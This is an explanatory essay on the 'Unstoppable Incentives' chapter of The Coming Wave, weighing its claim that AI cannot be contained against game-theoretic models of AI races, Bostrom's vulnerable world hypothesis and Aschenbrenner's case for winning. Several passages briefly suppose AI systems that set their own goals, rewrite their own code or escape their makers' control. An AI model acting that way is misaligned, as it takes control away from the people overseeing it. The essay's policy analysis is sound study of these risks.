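# "Unstoppable Incentives": The Coming Wave's argument that AI cannot be contained

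## The book and what it means by containment

*The Coming Wave* is a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, with Michael Bhaskar, about artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, which involves designing new organisms or redesigning existing ones. They argue that these technologies will probably spread beyond anyone's control, that the spread could bring down governments or worse, and that people must still find a way to prevent this. Chapter 8, "Unstoppable Incentives", explains why so many people will keep building the technologies despite the danger.

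Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone counselling service. In 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2022 he left Google to co-found Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, and he now heads Microsoft AI. Bhaskar is a writer and publisher who was a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind between 2017 and 2019.

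Suleyman builds the technology he warns about. When the book came out, he told Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that within 18 months Inflection would be training models a hundred times larger than the frontier models of the day. He also wanted limits on the free release of powerful models, and admitted that this was "a bit of a total conflict of interest" given how much money he had raised to build his own. His work gives him first-hand knowledge of the incentives, but the belief that nobody can stop a technology is also convenient for anyone selling it.

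The book has four parts. Part 1 is a history of how technologies spread. Part 2 describes AI, synthetic biology and related technologies such as robotics and quantum computing. Its last two chapters explain why these are hard to contain. Chapter 7 lists four features of the technologies themselves, and Chapter 8, "Unstoppable Incentives", lists what drives the people behind them: rivalry between states, open research, profit, global problems and ego. Part 3 follows the consequences for the nation-state, and Part 4 proposes remedies. If the incentives are as strong as Chapter 8's title suggests, the problems described in Part 3 become likely, and every remedy in Part 4 has to work against those incentives.

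### Monitoring, limiting and stopping

Whether containment will fail depends on how it is defined, and *The Coming Wave* defines it in slightly different ways. In the glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar define it as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The Chapter 3 text, which the publisher reprinted as Suleyman's *From the Page* (2025), defines it as the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage, and in some circumstances to keep it from spreading in the first place. Chapter 1 describes it as "controlling, curbing, or even stopping". Neither chapter's version mentions monitoring.

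Some of these abilities are much harder to achieve than others. Monitoring a technology means knowing who has it and roughly what they do with it. Limiting it means slowing it down, or restricting who may use it and for what, as governments do with medicines and aircraft. Stopping it means preventing its development or taking it out of use, as governments did with CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer.

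The title of Chapter 1, "Containment is not possible", makes a different claim under each of these meanings. The claim that nobody can stop AI everywhere and for good is fairly modest. One determined country is enough to make it true, and many supporters of regulation would agree with it. The claim that nobody can even monitor AI is much stronger and needs much more evidence, because it implies that governments could not find out who is training the largest systems. Evidence for the modest claim does not support the strong one, because failing to ban a technology does not stop a government from monitoring it. No government has got rid of the car, for example, but most register every car on the road. A failure to monitor AI would also rule out limiting or banning it, because a government cannot restrict a technology it cannot see.

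Peter McCluskey, a blogger who gave the book four stars in his *Book review*, wrote that he "can only guess" what Suleyman means by containment from the advice on how to achieve it. He found plenty on why containment in general is hard, but little on whether some rules are easier to enforce than others. The glossary does define containment, so his complaint is unfair if read literally. But the definition covers everything from watching a technology to closing it down, so the reader has to guess which of these is supposed to be impossible.

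Suleyman's other statements partly clarify what he means by containment. In an extract from the book, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), he asks readers to think of guardrails rather than a "magic box" that seals a technology away, except for things like rogue malware or pathogens. In the same month, Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) quoted him as preferring to "act too early and slow down some innovation" over regulating late. A few months later, in *Containment for AI* (2024), he wrote that the aim is "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled", though people should remain able, "at the limit", to say no. So when he writes about remedies, he mostly means limiting a technology, with stopping it as a last resort, but the historical failures he has in mind are mostly failures to stop one.

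### The historical premise

Suleyman and Bhaskar base their history on a "seemingly immutable law" that almost every foundational technology, from pickaxes and pottery to phones and planes, gets cheaper and easier to use and ends up everywhere. Suleyman's 2024 essay gives two examples. In the 1440s Europe had one printing press, Gutenberg's in Mainz, and fifty years later it had around 1,000. Carl Benz invented the first practical automobile in 1885 and had sold only 69 cars eight years later. A little over a century after that, the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines, in everything from lawnmowers to container ships.

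As a technology spreads, its makers lose control over how it is used, and Chapter 3 gives several examples. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. Alfred Nobel meant his explosives for mines and railways. Each new group of users adapts a tool in ways the inventor did not foresee, and there are more such groups as more people can afford it. This is why the "containment problem", as Suleyman and Bhaskar define it, covers both the tendency of technologies to spread and their tendency to have effects that nobody expected.

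The law is hard to fault as a summary of what happened to ploughs and pottery, but it succeeds partly because of how its terms are defined. A technology that people had refused for good would never have become foundational, so it could not appear on the list as a counterexample. The glossary also defines a wave as the "global diffusion or proliferation" of a generation of technology, so waves spread by definition. And hardly anyone with power ever tried to stop pottery, so its spread doesn't test whether restraint works. It is still sensible to expect cheap, useful, general tools to spread unless something holds them back, and AI fits that description well. Cases where people tried to hold a technology back are better evidence of whether it can be done.

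The book's examples of technologies that people tried to restrict include the crossbow and the mechanical loom. The best known is printing in the Ottoman Empire, which Suleyman uses as an example of a restriction that failed, according to a reviewer for the US Air Force's Air University. But Anton Howes, whose essay is the subject of Language Hat's *Did the Ottomans Ban Print?*, found conflicting claims about whether there was a ban at all and, if so, whether it covered Arabic characters, the Arabic and Turkish languages, or all printing. The delay is easier to establish. Sultan Ahmet III issued a decree permitting printing in Arabic script in 1727, some 280 years after Gutenberg. By comparison, the scribes' guild of Paris delayed the press by about 20 years.

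If the Ottoman restrictions caused even part of that delay, they are poor evidence that governments cannot limit a technology. Even a tenth of the delay would be a very long time in AI. The restrictions do support a narrower point that is closer to what worries Suleyman. A state that refuses a technology alone goes without it but does not stop it from spreading elsewhere, as presses did outside the Ottoman Empire.

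The book treats nuclear weapons as at best "a very partial and uneasy exception". States have used them in war only twice, both times in 1945, and arsenals are well below their 1980s peak. Suleyman acknowledges this but points to the thousands of warheads still in place, new states trying to build them, and a long record of accidents and near misses, from the Cuban missile crisis to nuclear materials that went missing from a US government employee's car in 2017.

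This is a demanding standard. Treaties, inspections and secrecy have kept the bomb in the hands of a few states for eighty years, but that doesn't count as true containment because the danger never went away. By the same standard, containment of AI will certainly fail. But many people would call it a success if dangerous AI were held as tightly as the bomb has been. Suleyman has a better reply to them in Chapter 7, where he argues that AI is much harder to control than a bomb.

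### Four features that make AI and synthetic biology harder to contain

Asymmetry means a small group can do damage disproportionate to its size or budget. According to the study guide publisher SuperSummary, Chapter 7 opens with the Ukrainian programmers, drone hobbyists and soldiers who in 2022 fitted cheap drones with small explosives and used them to help turn back a Russian advance.

Hyper-evolution is development so fast that rules cannot keep up. Suleyman points out that the computation used to train large AI models grew a billionfold in a decade. He expects similar acceleration wherever work moves from physical materials into software, as in drug design.

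An omni-use technology has very many purposes, both civilian and military. Suleyman writes that the more uses a technology has, the harder it is to contain, and he contrasts nuclear weapons, which have one purpose, with computers, which have many. Banning computers to stop hackers, for example, would also take them away from hospitals.

Autonomy means a system can act without a person directing each step. The book's test for it, which Suleyman calls the Modern Turing Test, is to give an AI $100,000 and ask it to make $1 million on Amazon in a few months. In his interview with Wiblin, he singled out models that set their own goals and models that rewrite their own code and retrain themselves as developments to watch closely.

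The four features create different problems for containment. Omni-use mainly counts against bans, because a ban would give up the technology's benefits. Autonomy makes a system harder to control once it is running. Asymmetry makes gaps in enforcement more dangerous, since a regime that catches nearly everyone may still miss the one person who matters. Only hyper-evolution bears directly on monitoring, and Suleyman says just that fast progress is "harder to track". He also names two facts that help containment in the near term: making advanced chips takes rare machines and know-how that few places have, and few people in the world could staff a synthetic biology company. Governments could use these limits to monitor or slow development, but they would do little to stop AI permanently.

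### The dilemma

Chapter 1 describes a seminar at which a professor showed how fast the price of DNA synthesisers was falling. These machines print strands of DNA to order, cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a garage bench. The professor thought that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". If the machines spread freely, sooner or later someone may use one for mass murder. To rule that out, a government would have to watch everyone who might own one, and Suleyman and Bhaskar fear that this ends in a "dystopian global surveillance system". They do not see giving up the technology as a way out, because states and companies will not renounce such an advantage alone, and societies without new technology tend to stagnate and collapse. The glossary therefore defines the dilemma as the prospect that both new technologies and their absence might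 lead to catastrophe or dystopia. Suleyman and Bhaskar call the route between the two the narrow path.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim about stagnation. Chapter 1 gives no example of a society that collapsed for want of new technology, and rejecting one technology, or developing it ten years more slowly, is very different from general stagnation. The tension between letting technology spread freely and imposing total surveillance is more serious, and it gets worse as the tools get cheaper.

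The dilemma also explains the book's odd structure. Chapter 1 is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and Chapter 13 "Containment Must Be Possible". Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs estimate in *AI's Wave* (2024), a review in Issues in Science and Technology, that three-quarters of the book is devoted to the first claim. Moving from the first claim to the second is bad logic, since needing containment does not make it possible, but two readings make the move more reasonable. One is that "not possible" was always a provisional judgement. Chapter 1 says that containment is not possible "on the face of it", which leaves room for people to change the conditions that make it so. Suleyman argues in the 2023 extract that regulation is essential but will not be enough, because it does not change the financial motives or the strategic rivalry, and he asks for "a completely new set of incentives". The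 other reading is that the meaning of "containment" changes during the book. In Chapter 1 it includes stopping the wave, while in Chapter 13 it means a set of guardrails. On the second reading, the two titles hardly contradict each other, and the pessimism of the first is less alarming than it sounds.

Chapter 14 of *The Coming Wave* sets out ten steps toward containment. In their own summary of the book, Bhaskar and Suleyman arrange these as concentric layers. Engineers would build safety measures into the systems, and auditors would check that they work. Governments would use choke points in the supply chain, such as advanced chips, to buy time. Critics would help make the technology, companies would change their structures so that profit no longer requires a heedless race, and governments would license and monitor what gets built. The next steps are treaties and new global institutions,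 a more cautious culture among researchers, and popular movements to press for all of these changes. The tenth step is to make the other nine fit together. None of the ten is a general ban. Mitcham and Fuchs, who find many of the proposals naive, quote the book as saying of choke points that the wave "can be slowed, at least for some period of time".

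## The five incentives and how the argument works

In Chapter 8, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that technology advances because people have strong reasons to build it, not under some power of its own. They discuss five of these reasons in turn.

### State rivalry

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean master of the board game Go, by four games to one. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, in Wuzhen, China. The Chinese government blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). Suleyman and Bhaskar call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into the space race. A program from a Google company had beaten China at its national pastime. In July 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to catch up with American AI research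 by 2020 and lead the world by 2030.

The matches do seem to have influenced policy. According to an article from CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, two professors who advised the Chinese government and helped shape the plan told The New York Times that the games had spurred politicians to invest in AI. Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese AI companies, made the Sputnik comparison before Suleyman did, in a piece on the website of the Canadian broadcaster TVO. He wrote that 280 million Chinese viewers had watched the games against Lee Sedol, but that the excitement "didn't quite rival" America's reaction to the satellite. Two months is very little time to write a national strategy, so Ke Jie's defeat probably added urgency to a plan that officials had already begun.

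Suleyman and Bhaskar use the story to show how one company's research result can prompt a whole state to act. They add that Chinese spending on research and development rose from 12% of the American level to 90% by 2020, and that China installs as many robots as the rest of the world combined. They also write that China is already ahead of the United States in AI. Their own Chapter 4 gives reason to doubt this, since the landmark language models it describes come from OpenAI and Google. But their argument doesn't depend on China being ahead, because a government that fears falling behind will spend money whether or not it is behind. Other countries are competing too. India has a self-reliance programme that aims at ownership of core technologies, and almost every country has an AI strategy.

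Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that governments assume their rivals are already in an arms race, and start one by acting on that assumption. Suppose two governments would both prefer to go slowly. Each suspects the other of secretly going fast, so it speeds up as a precaution. Each then takes the other's acceleration as proof that it was right, and they end up in a race neither wanted. Suleyman and Bhaskar conclude that holding back is too risky for any country.

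That conclusion is too strong for a race that starts this way. If mistaken beliefs keep the race going, better information could slow it, so even monitoring, the mildest form of containment, would help somewhat. Information would help much less if each government still wanted to be ahead after learning that the other had stopped. In that case, the governments would need a way to enforce an agreement.

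### Open research

Researchers earn jobs and reputations by publishing. Suleyman and Bhaskar call openness "science and technology's cardinal ideology", and Suleyman recalls that DeepMind learned early how much leading researchers valued the chance to publish when choosing an employer. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft regularly give away large amounts of their intellectual property. The main conference on neural networks had 90 papers in 1987 and almost 2,000 by the 2020s. Once a result is public, people in every country can use it and nobody can take it back.

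Discoveries also come from unexpected places. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, grew out of the Spanish researcher Francisco Mojica's work on microbes that live in salty water. Engineers developed graphics processing units, the chips modern AI depends on, to make computer games look more realistic. Neural networks were once so unfashionable that researchers removed the word "neural" from their papers. "Unstoppable Incentives" uses these examples to argue that nobody can steer research away from danger in advance, because nobody knows which work will turn out to be dangerous.

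This argument is convincing for early research. No regulator would have restricted gaming chips in the 1990s for fear of AI. But a regulator doesn't have to foresee a discovery to control what people do with it later. Now that governments know AI runs on these chips, they can track who buys them.

### Profit

Suleyman and Bhaskar's main example is the British railways. When the line between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830, forecasters expected 250 passengers a day, but within a month it was carrying 1,200. In 1844 the MP William Gladstone proposed an Act to encourage investment, and the boom of that decade became "arguably the greatest bubble in history". Many investors lost their money in the crash, but Britain kept the railways. The lesson for AI is that a financial crash need not get rid of a technology, so a burst bubble may not solve the containment problem.

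Competition pressures even companies that would rather stay out. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that when an innovation gives one firm an advantage, rivals that don't adopt it, leapfrog it or switch to something else lose market share and eventually go bust.

To show how large the financial incentive is, Suleyman and Bhaskar cite a forecast by the accounting and consulting firm PwC that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, and a McKinsey forecast of $4 trillion from biotechnology over the same period. The PwC figure is an estimate of extra output across the whole economy, not of AI companies' earnings, since some of the gain would go to the firms that use AI and to their customers. Even if the forecast turns out to be wrong, it can still attract investment, because investors act on what they expect.

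A more serious difficulty is that the forecast estimates what AI is worth, while the argument that AI cannot be contained depends on how much more it is worth without restrictions. If safety rules cost a tenth of the gain, to take an illustrative figure, the world economy would still be about $14.1 trillion larger with regulated AI than with none. The incentive to oppose the rules would be the other $1.6 trillion. The forecast is therefore a good reason to expect companies to build AI, but a much weaker reason to expect regulation to fail. Companies that make medicines and aircraft accept licensing because those products are still profitable with it.

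### Global challenges

Technology has solved very large problems before. Suleyman and Bhaskar report that around half of the world's people were seriously undernourished in 1945, compared with 10% now, in a population more than three times as large. American corn yields per hectare have tripled in fifty years. Climate change now calls for similar progress. The world is probably heading for two degrees of warming or more, and it still depends on ammonia, cement, plastics and steel, which are all hard to make without emissions. Suleyman and Bhaskar call it naive to think technology alone can solve such problems, but they see "no way through without it".

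People can need a technology without having a motive to build it. The world has needed to cut emissions for decades and, by The Coming Wave's own account, is still heading for two degrees of warming. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would gain from the cuts, but each country bears the full cost of its own share and gets only a small part of the benefit. A shared need is therefore a fairly weak incentive. It works better as an argument about what people would lose under a ban, and even then only for some of the technologies, since a program that searches for better battery materials need not be able to set its own goals.

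### Ego

Scientists and technologists want status, a legacy and to be first. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that if you look closely at a successful one, you will find someone "driven by raw ego". Some problems also attract people for their own sake. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, called such problems "technically sweet". Suleyman and Bhaskar cite the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who continued partly for national security and partly because they could see the problem was solvable. If this is right, some people would still want to build even without the money and the government orders.

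The Manhattan Project is an awkward example of this. The physicists' curiosity produced a bomb only because a government at war gave them an enormous budget. Ambitious AI researchers also need someone to pay for their computers. In synthetic biology, a determined person can do more alone. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe in Chapter 5 how a Chinese professor defied his field's ethical norms by editing human genomes, which led to the birth of twin girls in 2018. Any system that relies on researchers' good conduct has to deal with those who ignore such norms.

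### Why the number of incentives varies

The book and descriptions of it list between two and six incentives. The blurb from Penguin, the publisher, mentions only political and commercial ones. In Chapter 1, Suleyman and Bhaskar name three: geopolitical competition, financial rewards and an open culture of research. In Chapter 8 they add global challenges and ego, but near the end of the chapter they shorten the list to "nationalism, capitalism, and science". SuperSummary counts six because it separates national pride and strategic necessity from the arms race.

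These lists are consistent with the same facts. States, companies and research institutions are organised forces, and the other two incentives mostly work through them, as when an ambitious scientist joins a laboratory or a government pays for battery research. But because the lists vary, there is no single correct way to count the incentives, which is a problem for any argument that someone must overcome all of them.

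### From the incentives to the conclusion

The reasoning at the end of the chapter has five steps:

1. The incentives reinforce one another.
2. To contain the technologies, someone would have to overcome all of the incentives.
3. Only the nation-state might be able to do that.
4. States are already under strain, the technologies will add to it, and the states are racing one another.
5. So containment is improbable.

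The second step stays close to the book's wording, in which containment means "short-circuiting all these mutually reinforcing dynamics". On the third, Suleyman and Bhaskar write only that the nation-state could "perhaps" provide the solution. The conclusion is therefore milder than the chapter's title, because it treats containment as improbable, while "unstoppable" implies that it is impossible.

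Suleyman and Bhaskar compare the incentives working together to "one big slime mold slowly rolling toward an inevitable future". A slime mould is a simple organism that creeps toward food without a brain. Each academic or entrepreneur makes a tiny contribution to technology, nobody coordinates them, and if something blocks one route, the rest find another. Rivalry between states brings public money into research, research leads to new companies, and their profits pay for more research.

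The image suits academic science better than it suits the largest AI models, which only a few companies can afford to train. It also hides some conflicts between the incentives. Governments in a race and companies with competitors both have reason to keep discoveries secret, which works against open research. Secrecy wouldn't end the race, but fewer people could join it, and a government can enforce limits more easily on a few laboratories than on thousands.

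When incentives reinforce one another, weakening one also weakens those it reinforces. If rivalry between states brings money to AI companies, less rivalry would bring them less money. The first step of the argument therefore weakens the second, because the more closely the incentives depend on one another, the less need there is to overcome each of them separately.

The incentives are also unequal, as Suleyman and Bhaskar admit earlier in the chapter. They write that a government could, in theory, rein in research, clamp down on private business and curb ego-driven projects, but that it cannot "wave away hard-edged competition from its geopolitical rivals". Elsewhere they call profit perhaps the most entrenched incentive of all, and write that ego often drives progress more than states or shareholders do. These claims are compatible, because a government may be able to overrule even a very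 common motive. But if political will could cancel every incentive except state rivalry, the argument depends on state rivalry.

That makes the third step look odd, since it refers to "the nation-state" in the singular, and no single state can end a rivalry. Strain matters less here than it first seems, because even a government with plenty of money and authority would still hesitate to hold back alone. Containment would need several governments to agree, so the strength of the chapter's case for pessimism depends on how well it argues that they won't.

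### Wanting a technology and being able to build it

A simple calculation, which isn't from the book, illustrates how much depends on the claim that someone must overcome every incentive. Suppose governments have a 50% chance of neutralising each of the five, and that success with one doesn't change the odds of success with the others. Their chance of neutralising all five is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This is roughly why a long list of incentives feels so discouraging.

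The 3% depends on how the incentives are listed, however. Chapter 1's three incentives give 12.5% and SuperSummary's six give 1.6%, though both lists describe the same situation. The 3% also depends on the incentives being independent. If all five held or failed together, the chance would be 50%. If weakening one incentive strengthened another, the chance could be lower than 3%. For instance, a government might close private laboratories but move their work into military ones.

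The larger problem is that the calculation treats containment purely as a matter of removing motives. Any one motive is enough to make someone want to build a powerful AI model, so a government that works on motives has to deal with all of them. But building the model also takes advanced chips, electricity, money and skilled staff, and anyone who lacks one of these can't build it, so a government may need to control only one. If it has a 50% chance of controlling the supply of advanced chips, and nobody can train the largest models without them, it has at least a 50% chance of containing those models, even if all five incentives remain as strong as ever.

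So Suleyman and Bhaskar can be right that many people want these technologies and still be wrong that nobody can stop them. Even some pessimists leave room for this. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, in which the only constraints are "financial and physical". These constraints limit the competitors' means, and a government could tighten them. Suleyman himself wants to do so. His ten steps include using choke points, which Mitcham and Fuchs connect with export controls. Such controls would remove none of the five incentives, so his own proposals don't fit the claim that containment has to defeat them all.

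Bottlenecks such as the supply of chips can only partly contain AI, and the incentives help to weaken them. The more people want AI, the more they will pay for smuggled chips or to build their own chip factories. Developers also learn to get the same performance from smaller models. Suleyman and Bhaskar report that Inflection matched the performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with a system one twenty-fifth of the size. A limit on chips that keeps some ability out of reach today may therefore not do so in a few years. Chips matter less after training, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Limits on chips also offer little protection against someone who misuses a DNA synthesiser.

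Someone also has to enforce limits at a bottleneck, and the obvious candidates are governments that want the chips for themselves. Export controls let a government cut off a rival's supply while increasing its own. This limits who has the technology, but it also gives the rival a reason to build its own chip industry and may convince both sides that they are in a race. To contain AI everywhere, governments would have to accept limits on their own chips too.

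## How other accounts of AI races differ

Governments' willingness to accept limits on their own chips depends on what they think they would lose by stopping. Suleyman and Bhaskar think the loss looks so large that governments are unlikely to hold back. Other writers on AI races agree that competition is dangerous but disagree about what drives it and whether anyone can change that.

### How leads and enmity affect the danger

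*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works safely, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

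Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − D to overtake, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking when s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader sets its safety at D/e, the highest level at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake, or at 1 if D/e is more than 1.

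With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity falls to 0.2, safety rises to 1 and there is no chance of disaster. The technology and the lead are the same in all three cases.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about the teams' capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and capabilities that can fall anywhere between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have more reason to neglect safety. With five teams, the three figures rise to 60%, 67% and 67%.

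There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one.

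Better information might not calm a race, because a government that learns its rival is just behind may take more risks. Monitoring would help most if it showed governments whether others were keeping to an agreement without showing who was ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues' model supports Suleyman and Bhaskar's view that competitors can end up taking risks none of them wants. But it suggests that people can make a race safer without removing anyone's wish to build AI. In the model, state rivalry, profit and ego matter mainly because they affect how much a team minds losing. An agreement to share the gains would therefore reduce the danger even if every team kept building AI. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Their model assumes that every team understands the risk of disaster, so a team that dismissed the risk would take fewer safety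 precautions than the model predicts.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped build that model, has also asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No police force could have stopped everyone who wanted to use one. His vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this example. As the LessWrong post *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes it, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

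Bostrom calls the world's present state the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crime, and they have no reliable way to make one another cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom argues that making such a world safe would take far more preventive policing and global governance. In one of his illustrations, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He presents this as something safety might require and does not simply recommend it.

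Suleyman and Bhaskar's professor, with his example of a DNA synthesiser in a garage, describes much the same danger as Bostrom. They differ from Bostrom mainly over the remedy, since his is surveillance, which they see as the dystopia on one side of their dilemma. They also attribute the danger to a particular list of incentives, while Bostrom's hypothesis assumes that technology keeps advancing and doesn't depend on such a list. Even if profit and ego mattered much less than Suleyman and Bhaskar claim in Chapter 8, no one would be able to stop a dangerous invention.

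Policing and global governance deal with different problems, though. Mass surveillance is a response to weapons that one person can make at home. Training the largest AI models takes huge data centres, which inspectors could check without watching everyone. The choice between catastrophe and total surveillance is therefore a more immediate problem for synthetic biology than for the most advanced AI. It could become an immediate problem for AI too if powerful models became cheap enough to train at home.

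### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the United States should race and win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes the main steps of his argument from his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He considers it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at most intellectual work, will arrive by 2027. AI could then take over AI research and might speed up progress so much that a lead of a few months would be decisive. The leader could even overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by having robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

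Aschenbrenner expects China to be a formidable competitor once its government takes AGI seriously. He therefore calls for a trillion-dollar build-out of American computing and energy infrastructure, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he wants it to offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. He thinks China would agree because it would know it could no longer win.

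This plan partly resembles containment, since it ends in a non-proliferation regime. Aschenbrenner also agrees with Suleyman and Bhaskar that a country takes a grave risk by holding back alone. But the historical law in *The Coming Wave*, that useful technologies spread everywhere, counts against his plan, which works only if the United States keeps its lead long enough to use it. An article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge is "leaky", because competitors rapidly copy it, and that AI competition has no finish line. Aschenbrenner can answer that a lead of a few months would be enough, so the disagreement is partly about whether AI would improve faster than its secrets leaked.

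Aschenbrenner also assumes that the winner could control what it built. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main difference between people who expect the first superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds at everything, to bring dominance and those who expect it to bring extinction. The book's own warnings about autonomy are a reason to doubt the assumption. Like Suleyman, Aschenbrenner has money at stake. Soon after publishing the essays, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and Transformer put its size at over $1.5 billion.

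### Why racing might be self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two of Aschenbrenner's assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational and know this. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous for the country that started it:

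- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished.
- An AI strong enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. A decisive lead also requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control it.
- Whoever controlled the AI would have the same advantage over their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

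Secrecy does not easily protect the leader in an AI race, because a rival whose spies can steal the AI will catch up, and one whose spies can't has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Pessimists tend to assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

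Their example gives each government a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government that trusts its rival to hold back will also hold back, because it gets 10 by doing so and only 2 by racing. If the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

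With these payoffs, a government does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one in nine. If that chance is p, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. This fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

But the result assumes that holding back alone is only slightly worse than a mutual race. If holding back alone meant conquest, with a payoff of −50, a government would have to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a mutual race might end almost as badly. They also concede that racing can be rational. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that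 cares only about its own survival would then build it.

They agree with Suleyman and Bhaskar that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, since building it would take enormous, visible data centres and no economy yet depends on it. They acknowledge that more efficient training would make such a project easier to hide, and the book's evidence of shrinking models counts most against them on this point.

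Research published since then has not settled which dilemma applies. Abraham, Kavner and Moon start from the more pessimistic model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) suggests that adding existential risks to such a model could create conditions for cooperation.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show that whether states race depends on how bad governments think a loss of control would be. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of disaster. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, both race if they consider a disaster less than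 about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does too. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

Chapter 8's claim that holding back is too risky is therefore true for governments that worry little about losing control of AI, but may be false for those that worry a lot. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium still seems limited but is growing. Part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, so the trend is less steady than they suggest.

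### Whether China is racing to AGI

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, questions whether the United States and China are in an AI race for lasting dominance. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), which he wrote with Cave, had already warned that talk of a race could encourage corner-cutting on safety.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. The government mainly wants businesses to adopt AI, and they see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of China to resist regulation. One of Transformer's examples is a campaign against a California bill that would have required safety tests. On its website, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz,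 the campaign warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

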